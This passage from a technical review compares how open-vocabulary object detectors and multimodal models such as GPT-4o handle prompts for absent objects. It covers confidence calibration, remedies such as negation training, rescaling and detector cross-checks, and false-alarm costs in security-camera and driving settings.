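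|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 89.8% | 0.885 | 23.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 88.8% | 0.857 | 33.0% |
| OpenCLIP | 100% | 87.4% | 0.835 | 61.4% |
| InternVL2-76B | 97% | 88.3% | 0.741 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 86.1% | 0.737 | 49.0% |

GPT-4o's stated confidence separated pictures of listed objects from pictures of unlisted ones better than OpenCLIP's similarity score did, even when Kim, Lee and Hwang compared them only on the pictures for which GPT-4o gave a usable reply. This is the closest available evidence, but it concerns whole-picture classification, and detectors get a lot of further training on bounding boxes. GPT-4o also did much worse when the unlisted object resembled a listed one. It failed to reject 39% of the pictures in the hardest such set, but only 2% of those from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

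InternVL2-76B's AUROC shows that its scores partly separate pictures with listed objects from those without, even though its false positive rate is 100%. The model gave a score of 0 to many pictures, including some that showed listed objects. If more than 5% of the pictures with listed objects score exactly 0, the only threshold that keeps 95% of them is 0, which also accepts every other picture. This problem is common with stated confidence because models use only a few round numbers.

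The rescaling probably made the scores more extreme than the models' own figures. Kim, Lee and Hwang applied a softmax to those figures, apparently on the 0–100 scale, where a lead of 5 points becomes odds of about 148 to 1. For one picture of a centipede, GPT-4o gave 40 to "centipede", 45 to "snail" and 80 to "none of these classes". These scores favour a wrong answer with some doubt, but the softmax turns them into near-certainty that nothing on the list fits.

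The study reports an ECE of 2.4% for both GPT-4o and OpenCLIP. This covers only pictures whose object is on the list, so it doesn't show how far to trust GPT-4o when the object is not listed. A model can also have a low ECE and still rarely be right. LLaVA-1.6 had an ECE of 4.4% but was right about only 2.45% of the pictures whose object was listed. Its ECE was presumably low because it rejected nearly everything and so gave the listed classes very little confidence.

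### Are models reluctant to answer outside the list?

Kim, Lee and Hwang conclude that multimodal models tend to avoid answers outside the categories in the prompt, possibly because they are trained on pictures paired with descriptions. In a smaller run on 4,170 pictures, InternVL2-26B chose "none of these classes" for only 27% of the pictures whose category was not listed, which supports the claim. GPT-4o chose it for 84%, so its tendency to avoid such answers, if any, is mild.

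Other observations in the study suggest the opposite. Before the researchers added the "none" option, models often named things that weren't on the list. Some of the errors are also debatable. For example, InternVL2-26B labelled a picture of a spider "spider web" with a confidence of 99.99, which counts as wrong even though the picture does show a web.

The proposed remedy, ReGuide, first has the model suggest 20 similar and 20 dissimilar class names for the picture, then adds them to the list. The model had labelled one picture of a doughnut as the listed class "bagel", but with ReGuide it chose its own suggestion, "chocolate dipped donut". GPT-4o's share of correct rejections rose from 84% to 96% and its AUROC from 0.899 to 0.946, but its share of usable replies fell from 88% to 80%. The effect resembles that of including the grass as well as the tractor in a detector's prompt, since both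 systems do better when they have a correct option to choose.

### Different wording, different winner

Multimodal models lose much of their lead over detectors when they are asked to find an object rather than to say whether it is there. Carion and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same pairs of images and phrases as the detectors in their SAM 3 test. Its Matthews correlation for deciding whether the object was present was 0.29, which is better than Grounding DINO and LLMDet but well below OWLv2's 0.46. However, Gemini outlined the objects that were present better than OWLv2 did, with an F1 of 46 against 37, so its errors about presence don't seem to come from failing to recognize what the objects look like.

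The prompt given to Gemini came from a Google segmentation demonstration and asked for outlines, which may have encouraged it to produce some. *KnowDR-REC* (2025) tested the same model, among others, with two kinds of request. Every model was overconfident when asked to locate something absent, and even the best, Qwen-VL-Max, rejected only about half of such requests. When asked only whether the target existed, most models did little better than chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 Vision did well. Gemini's poor result against OWLv2 may therefore be due as much to the request as to the model.

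Two more studies used gRefCOCO, a test in which some descriptions match nothing in the picture. *VIRO* (2026) reports that Grounding DINO correctly returned no box for 22.8% of those descriptions in a part of the test mostly about people, and for 16.0% in a part covering other objects. In *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026), the multimodal model Qwen3.5-9B scored 27.2% and 14.8% on the same two parts. Neither system appears to have been trained for the task. Their scores are similar, though the two studies used different prompts and settings.

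Training changed both results far more than the choice of system did. After training, a larger Grounding DINO reached 62.7% and 59.5%, and Qwen reached 89.4% and 83.8%. But on the first part of the test, training lowered Qwen's score on descriptions that match one object from 90.4 to 73.9.

### Why the two kinds of confidence don't match up

A detector scores each box, while GPT-4o's stated confidence covers its whole answer, so comparing them requires combining the box scores into one number. Suppose a detector draws three false "tractor" boxes on the golden retriever, scored 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and GPT-4o wrongly answers "yes" with 90% confidence. GPT-4o is overconfident by 90 points. The detector is overconfident by 50 points if we average its scores and by 60 if we take the highest. If we treat the boxes as independent evidence, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6,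 which makes the detector overconfident by 88 points. This last method is the worst of the three because the boxes all cover the same dog and so aren't independent. It also fails when there are many weak candidates, since 900 boxes scored 0.01 each would combine to near-certainty that a tractor is present.

Giving a multimodal model's boxes their own scores creates a different difficulty. In *Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension*, Wu and Zhang (2026) wanted to compare how badly detectors and multimodal models fail on absent objects, since a pass-or-fail test gives zero both to a model with one low-confidence false box and to a model with five high-confidence ones. For multimodal models that give no score, they average the probabilities of the words that spell out each box's coordinates, then multiply the confidences of all the false boxes together. But those probabilities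 measure how sure the model is about where to draw the box, which can be high even when the model has no good reason to think the object is there.

The choice of score can also change which errors a model makes. *DetPO* (2026) re-scored Qwen3-VL's boxes with a method based on questions about the picture, and found fewer false boxes but considerably more missed objects.

Any comparison between detectors and multimodal models also depends partly on the detector's threshold. When Guo and colleagues lowered OWLv2's threshold, its rate of false reports on removed parts rose from 16% to 58%. GPT-4o's plain "yes" or "no" can't be adjusted this way, though a threshold can be applied to its probability of "yes" if the provider reveals it.

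### What a fair test would look like

A fair comparison needs to test every system on the same image-prompt pairs, and people should check whether each object is present. Neither kind of system should have helped choose the images. *DASH* (2025) is useful for exposing errors in multimodal models, but it is unsuitable for this comparison because its search discarded images in which OWLv2, a detector, found the object. This favours OWLv2.

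Each system then gives one presence score per pair:

1. For a detector, run it with the threshold close to zero and take the highest-scoring box. If there is no box at all, the score is 0.
2. For a multimodal model, ask whether the object is in the picture and how sure the model is, then convert the answer to confidence that the object is present.
3. Count refusals and unreadable replies, and report them. GPT-4o gave no usable reply to about 15% of Kim, Lee and Hwang's pictures, and leaving out the hardest cases can flatter a model.

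Taking the highest score is close to what Guo and colleagues did with OWLv2. Any threshold that users will act on should be chosen using separate pictures. Results should also be reported separately for present and absent objects, as *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) does for the accuracy of specialist detectors and multimodal models. The test needs about 1,000 absent-object prompts to measure the false-report rate to within 3 percentage points.

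The table below works through such a test with ten pairs. All the scores are invented.

| Prompt and picture | Present? | Detector's highest score | Multimodal model's answer | Its presence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a garden | yes | 0.62 | yes, 98% | 0.98 |
| Tractor in a field | yes | 0.55 | yes, 95% | 0.95 |
| Half-hidden bicycle | yes | 0.31 | yes, 90% | 0.90 |
| Small mug on a desk | yes | 0.14 | yes, 90% | 0.90 |
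| Distant bird | yes | 0.08 | no, 80% | 0.20 |
| Tractor, in the dog photograph | no | 0.48 | no, 99% | 0.01 |
| "Braxl", in a street | no | 0.26 | no, 90% | 0.10 |
| Piano, in a field | no | 0.22 | no, 99% | 0.01 |
| Refrigerator, in a kitchen without one | no | 0.12 | yes, 90% | 0.90 |
| Engines, on an aeroplane without them | no | 0.10 | yes, 95% | 0.95 |

The detector is less overconfident than the multimodal model on absent objects, with a mean score of 0.24 against 0.39. It is much more underconfident on present objects, where the means are 0.34 and 0.79. The detector gives low scores to nearly everything, so its low scores on absent objects don't show that it can distinguish them from present ones. It does this less well than the multimodal model, with an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.78.

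The better choice also depends on whether the user needs to find more objects or avoid false reports. A user who needs to find four of the five present objects has to accept three false reports from the detector but only two from the multimodal model. If the user can accept only one false report, the detector finds three objects and the multimodal model finds two.

The Brier score combines a model's errors on present and absent objects into one number, and lower is better. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, the multimodal model scores 0.24 and the detector 0.28. If nine in ten prompts named absent objects and the confidence scores otherwise followed the same pattern, the detector would score 0.11 and the multimodal model 0.32. But a program that ignored the picture and always gave a 0.10 probability that the object was present would then score 0.09, better than both.

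## What reduces false detections and makes confidence more reliable?

Rescaling a detector's scores can improve its calibration, but separating a high-scoring false box from lower-scoring correct ones requires other information. That information can come from training on absent objects, from examples of what to avoid, or from a second model. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies on prompts for absent objects, and many of the results come from pictures that contain the object.

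### Training on objects that are not there

The most direct remedy is to train the detector on images that contain none of the objects named in the prompt. Every box the detector predicts on these images is an error, so training lowers its score. SAM 3, which was trained on prompts for absent concepts, is the most encouraging example, but it also has a presence token and much more training data, so its results don't show how much those prompts contributed.

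Ruis and colleagues object that there are too many absent classes for training to cover. If each of LLMDet's 1.12 million training pictures shows ten of the 1,203 LVIS classes, there are about 1.3 billion pairs of a picture and an absent class, and users can also type words that aren't in LVIS. The detector that labelled a red panda as jenga blocks did so despite having trained on many more absent objects than Grounding DINO.

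A detector doesn't need to see every pair if it learns a general rule for rejecting poor matches, so the objection is weaker than it looks. A few striking mistakes show that the extra training didn't eliminate errors, but not how much it reduced the error rate. Measuring that would require training several versions of one detector with different numbers of absent names, then testing them on names that none of them had seen.

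### Training on "not" and "without"

A related error occurs when the object is present but the description excludes it. If a user asks for "a person without a hat" and everyone in the picture wears one, the right answer is an empty list, but detectors tend to ignore "without" and box a person anyway. *What "Not" to Detect* attributes this partly to how rare negation words are in training data. They make up about 0.04% of the words in Flickr30k, a widely used set of captioned photographs.

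The paper's remedy is CoVAND, a training set in which 9.29% of the words are negations. To build it, the researchers drew a red box around an object in a Flickr30k picture and had GPT-4o do three things:

1. List attributes that the object has and plausible ones that it lacks.
2. Write a true caption that denies a missing attribute, and a false caption that denies a visible one. For a woman in a hat and no hoodie, these might be "a woman without a red hoodie" and "a woman without a hat".
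3. Check both captions against the picture, and try again if either fails.

Another person in the picture might fit the false caption, so a model then checks every other box of the same type. The result is 91,110 captions for 23,876 pictures.

The researchers also changed how the detector reads text. Detectors usually split "not lying" into separate tokens, which makes it easy to lose the "not". A module called NegToMe merges them into one vector:

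merged vector = (β × "not" + "lying") / (β + 1)

With β = 2, "not" supplies two thirds of the merged vector. The table shows Grounding DINO's false positive rate on two tests with negated descriptions. The CoVAND rows use a small version of the dataset.

| Further training | OVDEval, negation part | D3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary Flickr30k captions | 59.9% | 67.8% |
| CoVAND | 48.6% | 64.0% |
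| CoVAND and NegToMe, β = 1 | 50.8% | 63.7% |
| CoVAND and NegToMe, β = 2 | 48.5% | 63.3% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the data. NegToMe improved accuracy but hardly changed the false positive rate. With the full dataset, the rate on OVDEval fell further, to 44.1%. The gain on D3 was much smaller, and the detector still failed to reject most of the cases it should have.

The training changed less than 0.1% of the detector's parameters and ran on only two graphics cards, though GPT-4o first had to write the captions.

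The researchers also had Grounding DINO choose the best of four captions for a picture. When the right caption said that something was absent, the detector chose it 13.4% of the time before training and 23.4% afterwards. Guessing would give 25%, so training mostly removed a bias against such captions and added little understanding of them.

These tests don't cover prompts that simply name an absent object. The prompt "tractor" contains no negation, and CoVAND's captions are all about objects that are in the picture. The training might still reduce false tractor detections, because it trains the detector to reject phrases, but the published results don't show whether it does.

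### Why rescaling can't remove a false box

Temperature scaling, the correction that Ingrisch and colleagues tried on YOLO-World, changes a score s to

s′ = σ(log(s / (1 − s)) / T)

A single temperature can't lower the scores of both strong and weak false boxes. With T = 2, the score of a false tractor drops from 0.90 to 0.75, which is an improvement, but a false tractor at 0.10 rises to 0.25. With the reported value of T = 0.6, the weak box's score falls and the strong box's score rises.

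A more flexible formula could lower both, but it would still leave the boxes in the same order. Let f be any function that gives a higher output for a higher score. A box with original score s passes the threshold t after the correction if f(s) ≥ t, or equivalently if s ≥ f⁻¹(t). In the example with T = 2, a threshold of 0.25 keeps exactly the boxes that a threshold of 0.10 kept before. Moving the threshold on the original scores can therefore achieve every trade-off between missed objects and false boxes that is available after the correction.

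Rescaling is still worthwhile for anyone who uses the score as a probability. It can also adjust for how often people ask for absent objects. If a system gives one calibrated presence score per prompt, the correction for a new mix of prompts is

new odds = old odds × (odds of presence in the new mix / odds of presence in the old mix)

Suppose a developer calibrated the scores on equal numbers of prompts naming present and absent objects, but in use only one prompt in ten names a present object. The odds that the object is present, before seeing the score, fall from 1 to 1/9. A score of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, and multiplying these by 1/9 gives new odds of 0.17, or a corrected score of 0.14. This correction works only if the system behaves the same way in both settings on present objects and on absent ones, and if the user knows the new mix at least roughly.

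### Corrections that use the picture

A correction has to use something besides the score to change the order of the boxes. Soon and Hsieh's temperatures also depend on box size, but they raised the scores of false small boxes along with those of correct ones.

*DetRefiner* (2026) adds a separate network to an existing detector to get more information from the image, without changing the detector. One part of the network estimates which classes fit the whole scene, and another estimates which classes match each small patch. DetRefiner then combines both estimates with the detector's score for each box.

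In one of its published examples, a street scene, the correction suppressed a false recliner detection but left a confident false seahorse, whose score fell only slightly and stayed above the 0.3 threshold. In another, a skateboarding picture, the correction raised the scores of some false "boot" boxes and added new ones because the objects looked like boots. The paper concludes that the method suits moderate errors, but that a badly wrong initial score can still dominate the result. The method is therefore least likely to remove the most overconfident false boxes.

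The tests were also easier than prompting for a single absent object. The detectors received all 80 COCO class names at once and the LVIS names in groups of 40. A list that long often includes something visible, which already suppresses many false boxes.

Lowering the scores of boxes that look like background or fit an object badly wouldn't help much. The false tractor box fits a real dog closely, and only its label is wrong.

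### Refusing whatever fits no known class

Another approach lets the detector reject a region altogether. Miller and colleagues proposed GMM-Det for conventional detectors in their 2021 work on open-set errors. It uses Gaussian mixtures to model the outputs for each known class as a set of clusters, and rejects any detection far from all of them. If a detector wasn't trained on sheep, its output for a sheep should then fall outside the clusters for cows and horses.

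*OOVDet* extends the idea to a detector with text prompts. It adds one class, "out-of-vocabulary", for everything the list of names leaves out. Since no training examples exist for that class, the method makes its own. It adds noise to the text vectors of the listed names and takes vectors from the thin outer edge of the resulting cloud as stand-ins for unlisted names. It also picks the image regions about which the detector is least certain as stand-ins for unlisted objects. Training then pushes these regions away from places where known objects are densely packed. The density at a point z is

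p(z) = (1/N) Σᵢ (2πh²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2h²)

where the zᵢ are the feature vectors of N known objects, d is their length, and h is the *bandwidth*, which sets how far each object's influence spreads.

On a version of COCO with 40 listed and 40 unlisted classes, *OOVDet* gave 4,222 unlisted objects the name of a listed class, about half as many as RegionCLIP, the detector it builds on (8,252). An older rejection rule, Max Energy, reduced the number almost as much, to 4,278. *OOVDet* has a clearer advantage over Max Energy in accuracy on listed classes and in finding unlisted objects and marking them as unknown (27.6% found, against 21.6%).

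The method is also very sensitive to the bandwidth. These results come from a smaller test based on Pascal VOC, with 15 listed classes and five unlisted ones.

| Bandwidth h | Unlisted objects found | AP on listed classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69.3% | 57.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 56.1 |
| 0.6 | 26.8% | 57.8 |
| 0.8 (chosen) | 56.4% | 58.7 |
| 0.9 | 73.3% | 58.0 |

Accuracy on listed classes stays within about three points, while the ability to find unknown objects almost disappears and then recovers. A developer who checked only ordinary AP would therefore miss the failure.

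This test measures how the detector handles objects that nobody named, and doesn't count false boxes for names that match nothing in the image. Both errors occur at once when the detector labels an unlisted dog "tractor", and rejecting the dog as unknown would then fix both. But the method builds its boundaries around a list of names fixed during training, which took 120,000 steps on four graphics cards. It is unclear how well those boundaries would work for a word that a user types later.

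### Showing the detector what to avoid

A user who knows what the detector is likely to confuse can show it an example. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *T-Rex-Omni*, built a detector that takes pictures as prompts in place of text. The user draws a box around a muffin to say what to find, and can draw another around a Chihuahua to say what to leave out. The score for each candidate region is

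score = σ(S₊ − β × S₋)

where S₊ is the region's similarity to the muffin example, S₋ is its highest similarity to any of the negative examples, and β is 0.3.

In an invented example, a Chihuahua has a similarity of 2 to the muffin and 4 to the negative example, while a blurry muffin has 1.5 and 0. Without the negative example, the dog scores 0.88 and the blurry muffin 0.82. With it, the dog falls to 0.69 and the blurry muffin stays at 0.82. The blurry muffin now ranks above the dog, a change in order that temperature scaling cannot produce.

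Using negative examples raised AP on COCO from 38.8 to 41.8 without any retraining, and further training brought it to 43.6. The software made the negative examples in these tests automatically by shifting and resizing the correct boxes by a large amount, so a negative example for a muffin was a badly placed box around a muffin, not a lookalike such as a Chihuahua. The gain may come largely from suppressing badly placed boxes. Zhou and colleagues show the Chihuahua case in a picture but give no error rate for negatives that users choose.

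They also don't report false boxes for objects that are absent. The method should help most when a user searches many similar pictures and keeps getting the same false match, such as a particular rock that the detector takes for a tractor. It offers less to someone who types a new word each time and can't predict what the detector will mistake for that object.

### A detector that checks a multimodal model

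A second model can supply evidence that the first one lacks. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use the detector OWL-ViT to check what a multimodal model claims to see. They reason that a real object should turn up in the same place however the query describes it. For the claim that a kitchen contains a refrigerator, the procedure is:

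1. Run the detector four times, with "refrigerator", "a photo of refrigerator", "an image containing refrigerator" and "refrigerator in the scene".
2. Average the highest score from each run. This is the semantic score.
3. Compare the four top boxes. The spatial score multiplies the share of boxes that form one overlapping group, their average IoU, and a measure of how clearly each top box beats the runner-up.
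4. Take the square root of the product of the two scores to get the overall evidence S.
5. Add the evidence to the multimodal model's own preference for "yes":

m′ = m + λ(S − τ)

Here m is the difference between the model's raw outputs (logits) for "yes" and "no", λ sets the strength of the correction, and τ is the level of evidence that counts as neutral. The answer is "yes" if m′ is zero or more.

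Suppose the model leans towards "yes" with m = 0.5, a probability of 0.62, and the four detector scores average 0.27. If the boxes coincide closely, with an average IoU of 0.9 and a lead over the runner-up of 0.7, the spatial score is 0.63 and S is 0.41. If they land in four different places, the rules set the first two factors to 0.25 each, so the spatial score falls to 0.04 and S to 0.11. With λ = 3 and τ = 0.3, m′ is 0.84 in the first case and −0.07 in the second, so scattered boxes change the answer to "no". (All the inputs except λ are invented.)

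Ren and colleagues tested the method on absent objects, using POPE questions about pictures from three datasets. They report accuracy A and the F1 score. Since half the questions name present objects, those two figures are enough to work out the share of present objects that the model recognises:

share recognised = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

The share of absent objects it rejects is then 2A minus that value. The table gives the results for adversarial questions, which are approximate because the published figures are averages over the three datasets.

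| Model | Right on absent objects | Right on present objects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69% → 86% | 91% → 80% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 38% → 78% | 97% → 83% |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 40% → 75% | 89% → 79% |

All three models rejected many more absent objects but missed more present ones. Overall accuracy rose by 3 points for LLaVA-1.5 and by 12 to 13 points for the other two. When the absent objects were chosen at random, LLaVA-1.5 already rejected about 91% of them. The added misses then outweighed the added correct rejections, and its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5%. Kim and colleagues' classifier had a similar effect on Qwen2-VL. This kind of check helps models that answer "yes" too often but can lower the accuracy of models that don't.

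More than half of the benefit comes from running the detector once with the object's plain name. On the hardest of the three datasets, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 77.7% without the check, 80.2% with this single run, and 82.0% with the full method.

The check also can't correct the most overconfident claims. The evidence S and the neutral level τ both lie between 0 and 1, so with λ = 3 the correction can lower m by at most 3. A "yes" with a probability above about 0.95 therefore stays a "yes" even if the detector finds nothing. Raising λ would allow larger corrections, but at λ = 5 LLaVA-1.5 recognised only 72% of present objects on that dataset, compared with 85% at λ = 2.

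Ren and colleagues check full descriptions and delete any claim with too little evidence. This reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with at least one false object from 49.4% to 32.8%. Deleting the same number of claims at random reduced it to 43.4%. Of the 1,569 claims, 373 were clearly false and 38 were ambiguous. The method deleted 464, so at least 53 deletions removed something that was really there. The check added 16% to the time per picture.

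### When both models make the same mistake

The reverse arrangement, in which a multimodal model reviews a detector's boxes, is easy to set up. The software crops each box and prompts the model to determine whether the crop shows a tractor. At a threshold of 0.25, LLMDet Swin-B would need an average of 2.4 reviews per prompt for an absent object.

How much either arrangement helps depends on whether the two models make mistakes on the same pictures. Guo and colleagues' results on removed parts give a sense of the range for a system that accepts a part only when both models report it. OWLv2 reported 58.5% of the removed parts at its lower threshold, and GPT-4o reported 41.5%.

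- If their mistakes never coincide, it makes no false reports.
- If their mistakes are independent, it makes false reports on 24% of the pictures.
- If GPT-4o errs only where OWLv2 also errs, it makes false reports on 41.5%, the same as GPT-4o alone.

In the last case, the second model makes the system worse. It removes no false reports and limits the system to the 80.5% of present parts that OWLv2 finds, whereas GPT-4o alone finds 93.2%.

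A multimodal model and a detector are more likely to share some kinds of mistakes than others. A multimodal model may report a refrigerator because kitchens usually have one, but a detector that compares regions with a word should be less likely to make that error. DASH found thousands of pictures that fooled a multimodal model but not OWLv2, although its search was designed to find such cases. A batter's helmet that looks like a cap could mislead both. Models with related image encoders may also make the same mistakes. LLaVA-1.5 and OWL-ViT both build on CLIP, though the gains Ren and colleagues found show that their errors don't overlap completely.

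Requiring agreement between several wordings doesn't solve this problem. If a detector draws its "tractor" box around the golden retriever for all four wordings, the boxes coincide and the spatial score is high. Repeated queries expose errors that change with the wording, but an error that stays the same looks like evidence that the object is present. On POPE's adversarial questions, the spatial score alone separated present from absent objects with an AUROC of only 0.63.

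### Flagging wrong boxes without a second model

Multimodal models also repeat their errors. In *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked four Qwen models for boxes and repeated each request with seven changes, such as a shifted picture or added noise. Between 21% and 48% of the wrong boxes stayed in place through all seven, so checking whether the answers changed would not have caught them.

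Their alternative looks for disagreement inside the model. Just before the model writes a box as text, a simple linear map predicts from its internal state h where the box will be. The map learns from the model's own past boxes, so it needs no human labels. The *residual* measures how far the prediction r(h) is from the written box b:

u = 1 − IoU(r(h), b)

A large residual suggests that the model wrote down a different object from the one its internal state pointed to. The software combines this with a second estimate g, which predicts from the internal state how much the box would move if the request were repeated:

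error score = z(g) + 0.5 × z(u)

where z puts both quantities on a common scale. The linear map is a poor detector by itself. On three of the models its boxes were right only 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for the written ones. But it only has to be accurate enough to show that the written box is somewhere else.

Cui and colleagues tested six models on 1,200 descriptions, looking in particular for boxes on the wrong object. People who reviewed the fifth of the answers with the highest error scores would catch 61% of these errors, compared with 51% using g alone, 31% using the probabilities of the coordinates, and 20% choosing answers at random. But the share of all errors caught was 52% with or without the residual, because reviewers using it found more wrong objects but fewer boxes of the wrong size. The residual is therefore useful when a box on the wrong object does more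 harm than one of the wrong size, as it might for a robot arm.

The method adds at most 13% to the running time in the three models timed. It needs access to the model's internal state, so outside users of closed models such as GPT-4o can't use it. It also works poorly on small objects, because the linear map isn't precise enough to separate neighbouring objects.

Part of the signal reflects how difficult the description is. When Cui and colleagues replaced a model's residual with the average residual of the other five models, the average worked about as well. When one model got a description right and another boxed the wrong object, the residual identified the model at fault in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Hard descriptions seem to be difficult for many models at once, so disagreement between models is a weaker safeguard in those cases. Adding an open-vocabulary detector's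 disagreement to g gave no detectable improvement on boxes around the wrong object.

Every description in this test matches one object in the picture, so the results don't apply directly to prompts for absent objects. The method might flag a false tractor box, since that is also a box around the wrong object. But if the picture has no tractor, the model's internal state may point to the dog from the start. The prediction and the written box would then agree, and the residual would be small.

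## What do these errors mean for perception systems in use?

Suppose a security camera takes one image a minute, and its software prompts a detector for 20 objects, one at a time, that are almost never there. That makes 28,800 prompts a day. At LLMDet Swin-B's average of 2.4 false boxes per absent-object prompt on LVIS, the system would draw about 69,000 false boxes a day. At 0.01 false boxes per prompt, it would still draw 288 a day, or one every five minutes on average.

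The threshold needed for the lower rate makes detectors miss more of the objects that are present. In the test by Ruis and colleagues, it cut LLMDet Swin-B's AP by nine tenths, which suggests that it discards most of the correct boxes. Even with attention sinks, AP stays below half of its original value.

Both rates come from LVIS photographs and may not hold for a camera in use. Pictures with more medium-sized and large objects produced more false boxes, so an empty corridor might give fewer than 2.4 per prompt and a full car park more. The daily total also depends on how the software prompts the detector. If it puts all 20 names into one prompt and each image still gets about 2.4 false boxes, the total is about 3,500 a day.

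A detector on a fixed camera also repeats its mistakes. If it takes a litter bin for a suitcase, it will probably do so again a minute later, and one false box a minute can add up to 1,440 in a day. Software that raises only one alarm for a box that stays in place would greatly reduce the number of alarms, but it wouldn't make the detector better at telling bins from suitcases.

Because the objects are so rare, most alarms are false even at the lower rate. If one of the 20 objects appears in ten images that day and the detector finds it every time, then at a rate of 0.01 false boxes per absent-object prompt, 10 of 298 boxes are right, or about 3%. At a rate of 2.4, a box that passes the threshold of 0.25 has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being right. To average one false box a day, the detector would need a rate of about 0.000035. A test would need about 288,000 absent-object prompts to expect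 even ten false boxes at that rate.

### Which error costs more

Whether 288 false boxes a day are acceptable depends on the cost of each one. Let F be the cost of a false report, M the cost of a missed object, and p the probability that the object is present. Reporting it is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives the rule

p > F / (F + M)

If missing an intruder is 500 times as bad as sending a guard out for nothing, the system should report anything with a probability above 1/501, or about 0.2%, of being an intruder.

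For inspection work, *Hallucination In Object Detection* (2021) argues that a false "present" is worse than a false "missing", because it can send an incomplete product to a customer or leave a fault in road infrastructure that causes an accident. The paper shows that three popular detectors make this error with bicycles, reporting parts in their usual places when those parts are missing. If a false "present" is 20 times as harmful as a false "missing", the system should accept a part only when p, the probability that it is present, is above 20/21, or about 95%.

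The rule works only if p is a real probability for the mix of prompts in use. In the camera example, a detector score of 0.25 looks far above the guard's limit of 0.2%, but the actual chance is only 1 in 7,000, or 0.014%. Treating the score as a probability would send the guard out thousands of times for nothing.

None of the studies discussed here traces a failure in a deployed product to a prompt for an absent object. The closest example is a 2023 issue on the software-sharing site GitHub, which Ruis and colleagues cite as evidence that practitioners noticed the false detections well before researchers studied them. The evidence for particular settings comes from stored or edited pictures.

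### Obstacles in street scenes

A driver-assistance system might prompt a detector to find any obstacle on the road, because nobody can list every object that could be there. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts of this kind on LostAndFound, a dataset of street scenes with objects such as toys in the road. The test used 179 images, each with one annotated obstacle of at least 3,000 pixels, and included only boxes that scored above 0.1.

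| Prompt | Grounding DINO, obstacles found | Grounding DINO, other boxes | YOLO-World, obstacles found | YOLO-World, other boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object | 154 | 1,888 | 22 | 0 |
| object, animal, person | 167 | 2,540 | 84 | 561 |
| object on the street | 162 | 2,033 | 133 | 197 |
| obstacle on the street | 118 | 1,562 | 9 | 1 |
| something on the street | 100 | 2,400 | 40 | 71 |

When prompted with "obstacle on the street", which may be the most natural phrase for a developer to choose, Grounding DINO missed 61 of the 179 obstacles and YOLO-World missed 170. Changing "obstacle" to "object" cut the misses to 17 and 46. Some of YOLO-World's misses may be correct boxes that scored below 0.1, so a lower threshold might recover them.

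Some of the other boxes are correct detections, because the annotators didn't mark every object in the pictures and a parked car or a bin fits the word "object". Even so, Grounding DINO draws about 11 extra boxes per picture when prompted with "object on the street", and a braking system would need some other way to tell which of them matter.

To test more varied obstacles, Mütze and colleagues had an image generator paint something new over each real obstacle, prompted with up to four random dictionary words. They removed failed attempts by hand, which left 3,539 pictures. When prompted with "object on the street", Grounding DINO found 74% of the painted obstacles and 91% of the real ones, while YOLO-World found 51% and 74%. The painted obstacles were clearly visible, but they were strange hybrids that didn't look fully realistic, which may explain part of the drop.

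Whether an obstacle was missed seemed to depend more on where it was than on what it was. Mütze and colleagues made four sets of painted pictures from the same scenes, and scenes with many misses in one set also had many in the others, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. They then took single scenes and painted 2,000 objects into each at random places on the road. The misses clustered in certain areas, even when every object was a robot. They used the same 100 × 130 pixel frame for every object in the LostAndFound scenes, so the size effect that Soon and Hsieh measured is unlikely to fully explain the clustering.

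These blind spots moved when the scene, the detector or the prompt changed, so a developer can't map them just once for each camera. An average over many scenes would also hide them. If a detector finds 90% of obstacles overall but nearly always misses those in one corner of one junction, its average confidence is a poor guide to its reliability in that corner.

In a smaller test, Mütze and colleagues replaced the obstacles with plain ovals. Grounding DINO drew a matching box around 175 of 179 white ovals and 162 of 179 grey ones, so a blank shape with sharp edges was enough to count as an "object on the street". In 21 pictures where the generator had painted out the obstacle and left only road, the detector never drew a box at that spot, so it wasn't reacting to traces of the editing. Whether a box around an oval is a false detection depends on what the user meant, which is a disadvantage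 of such general prompts.

### Objects missing from a driving system's list

A driving system can name the classes it expects and add the general prompt "object" to catch the rest. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World*, tested this on nuScenes, a large set of driving scenes. They listed only types of vehicle in the first stage, then added pedestrians and other traffic participants in later stages. At each stage, they counted how many unlisted objects the detector marked as unknown and how many it mislabeled as a listed class.

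With this list, YOLO-World found 2.1% of the unlisted objects in the first stage and 3.2% in the second. It mislabeled 12,316 unlisted objects as listed classes in the first stage and 4,486 in the second. According to Li and colleagues, the detector tends to mislabel unlisted objects that resemble a listed class and miss those that don't. If the listed class is absent from the picture, the wrong label is also a false detection.

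Driving scenes were much harder for the detector than everyday photographs. In the first stage of a similar test built from COCO and Pascal VOC, the same detector found 16.6% of unlisted objects. A developer who relied on that figure would overestimate the detector's performance on the road about eightfold.

The test also makes the detector look worse than it would in a real car, because any sensible developer would include pedestrians in the list. Using "object" as the catch-all may also have lowered its score. In the street-scene study, YOLO-World found 22 of 179 obstacles with "object" and 133 with "object on the street". Li and colleagues didn't test longer phrases, but they showed that adjusting a catch-all vector to the listed classes, together with extra training, raised the share found to 45.5% in the first stage.

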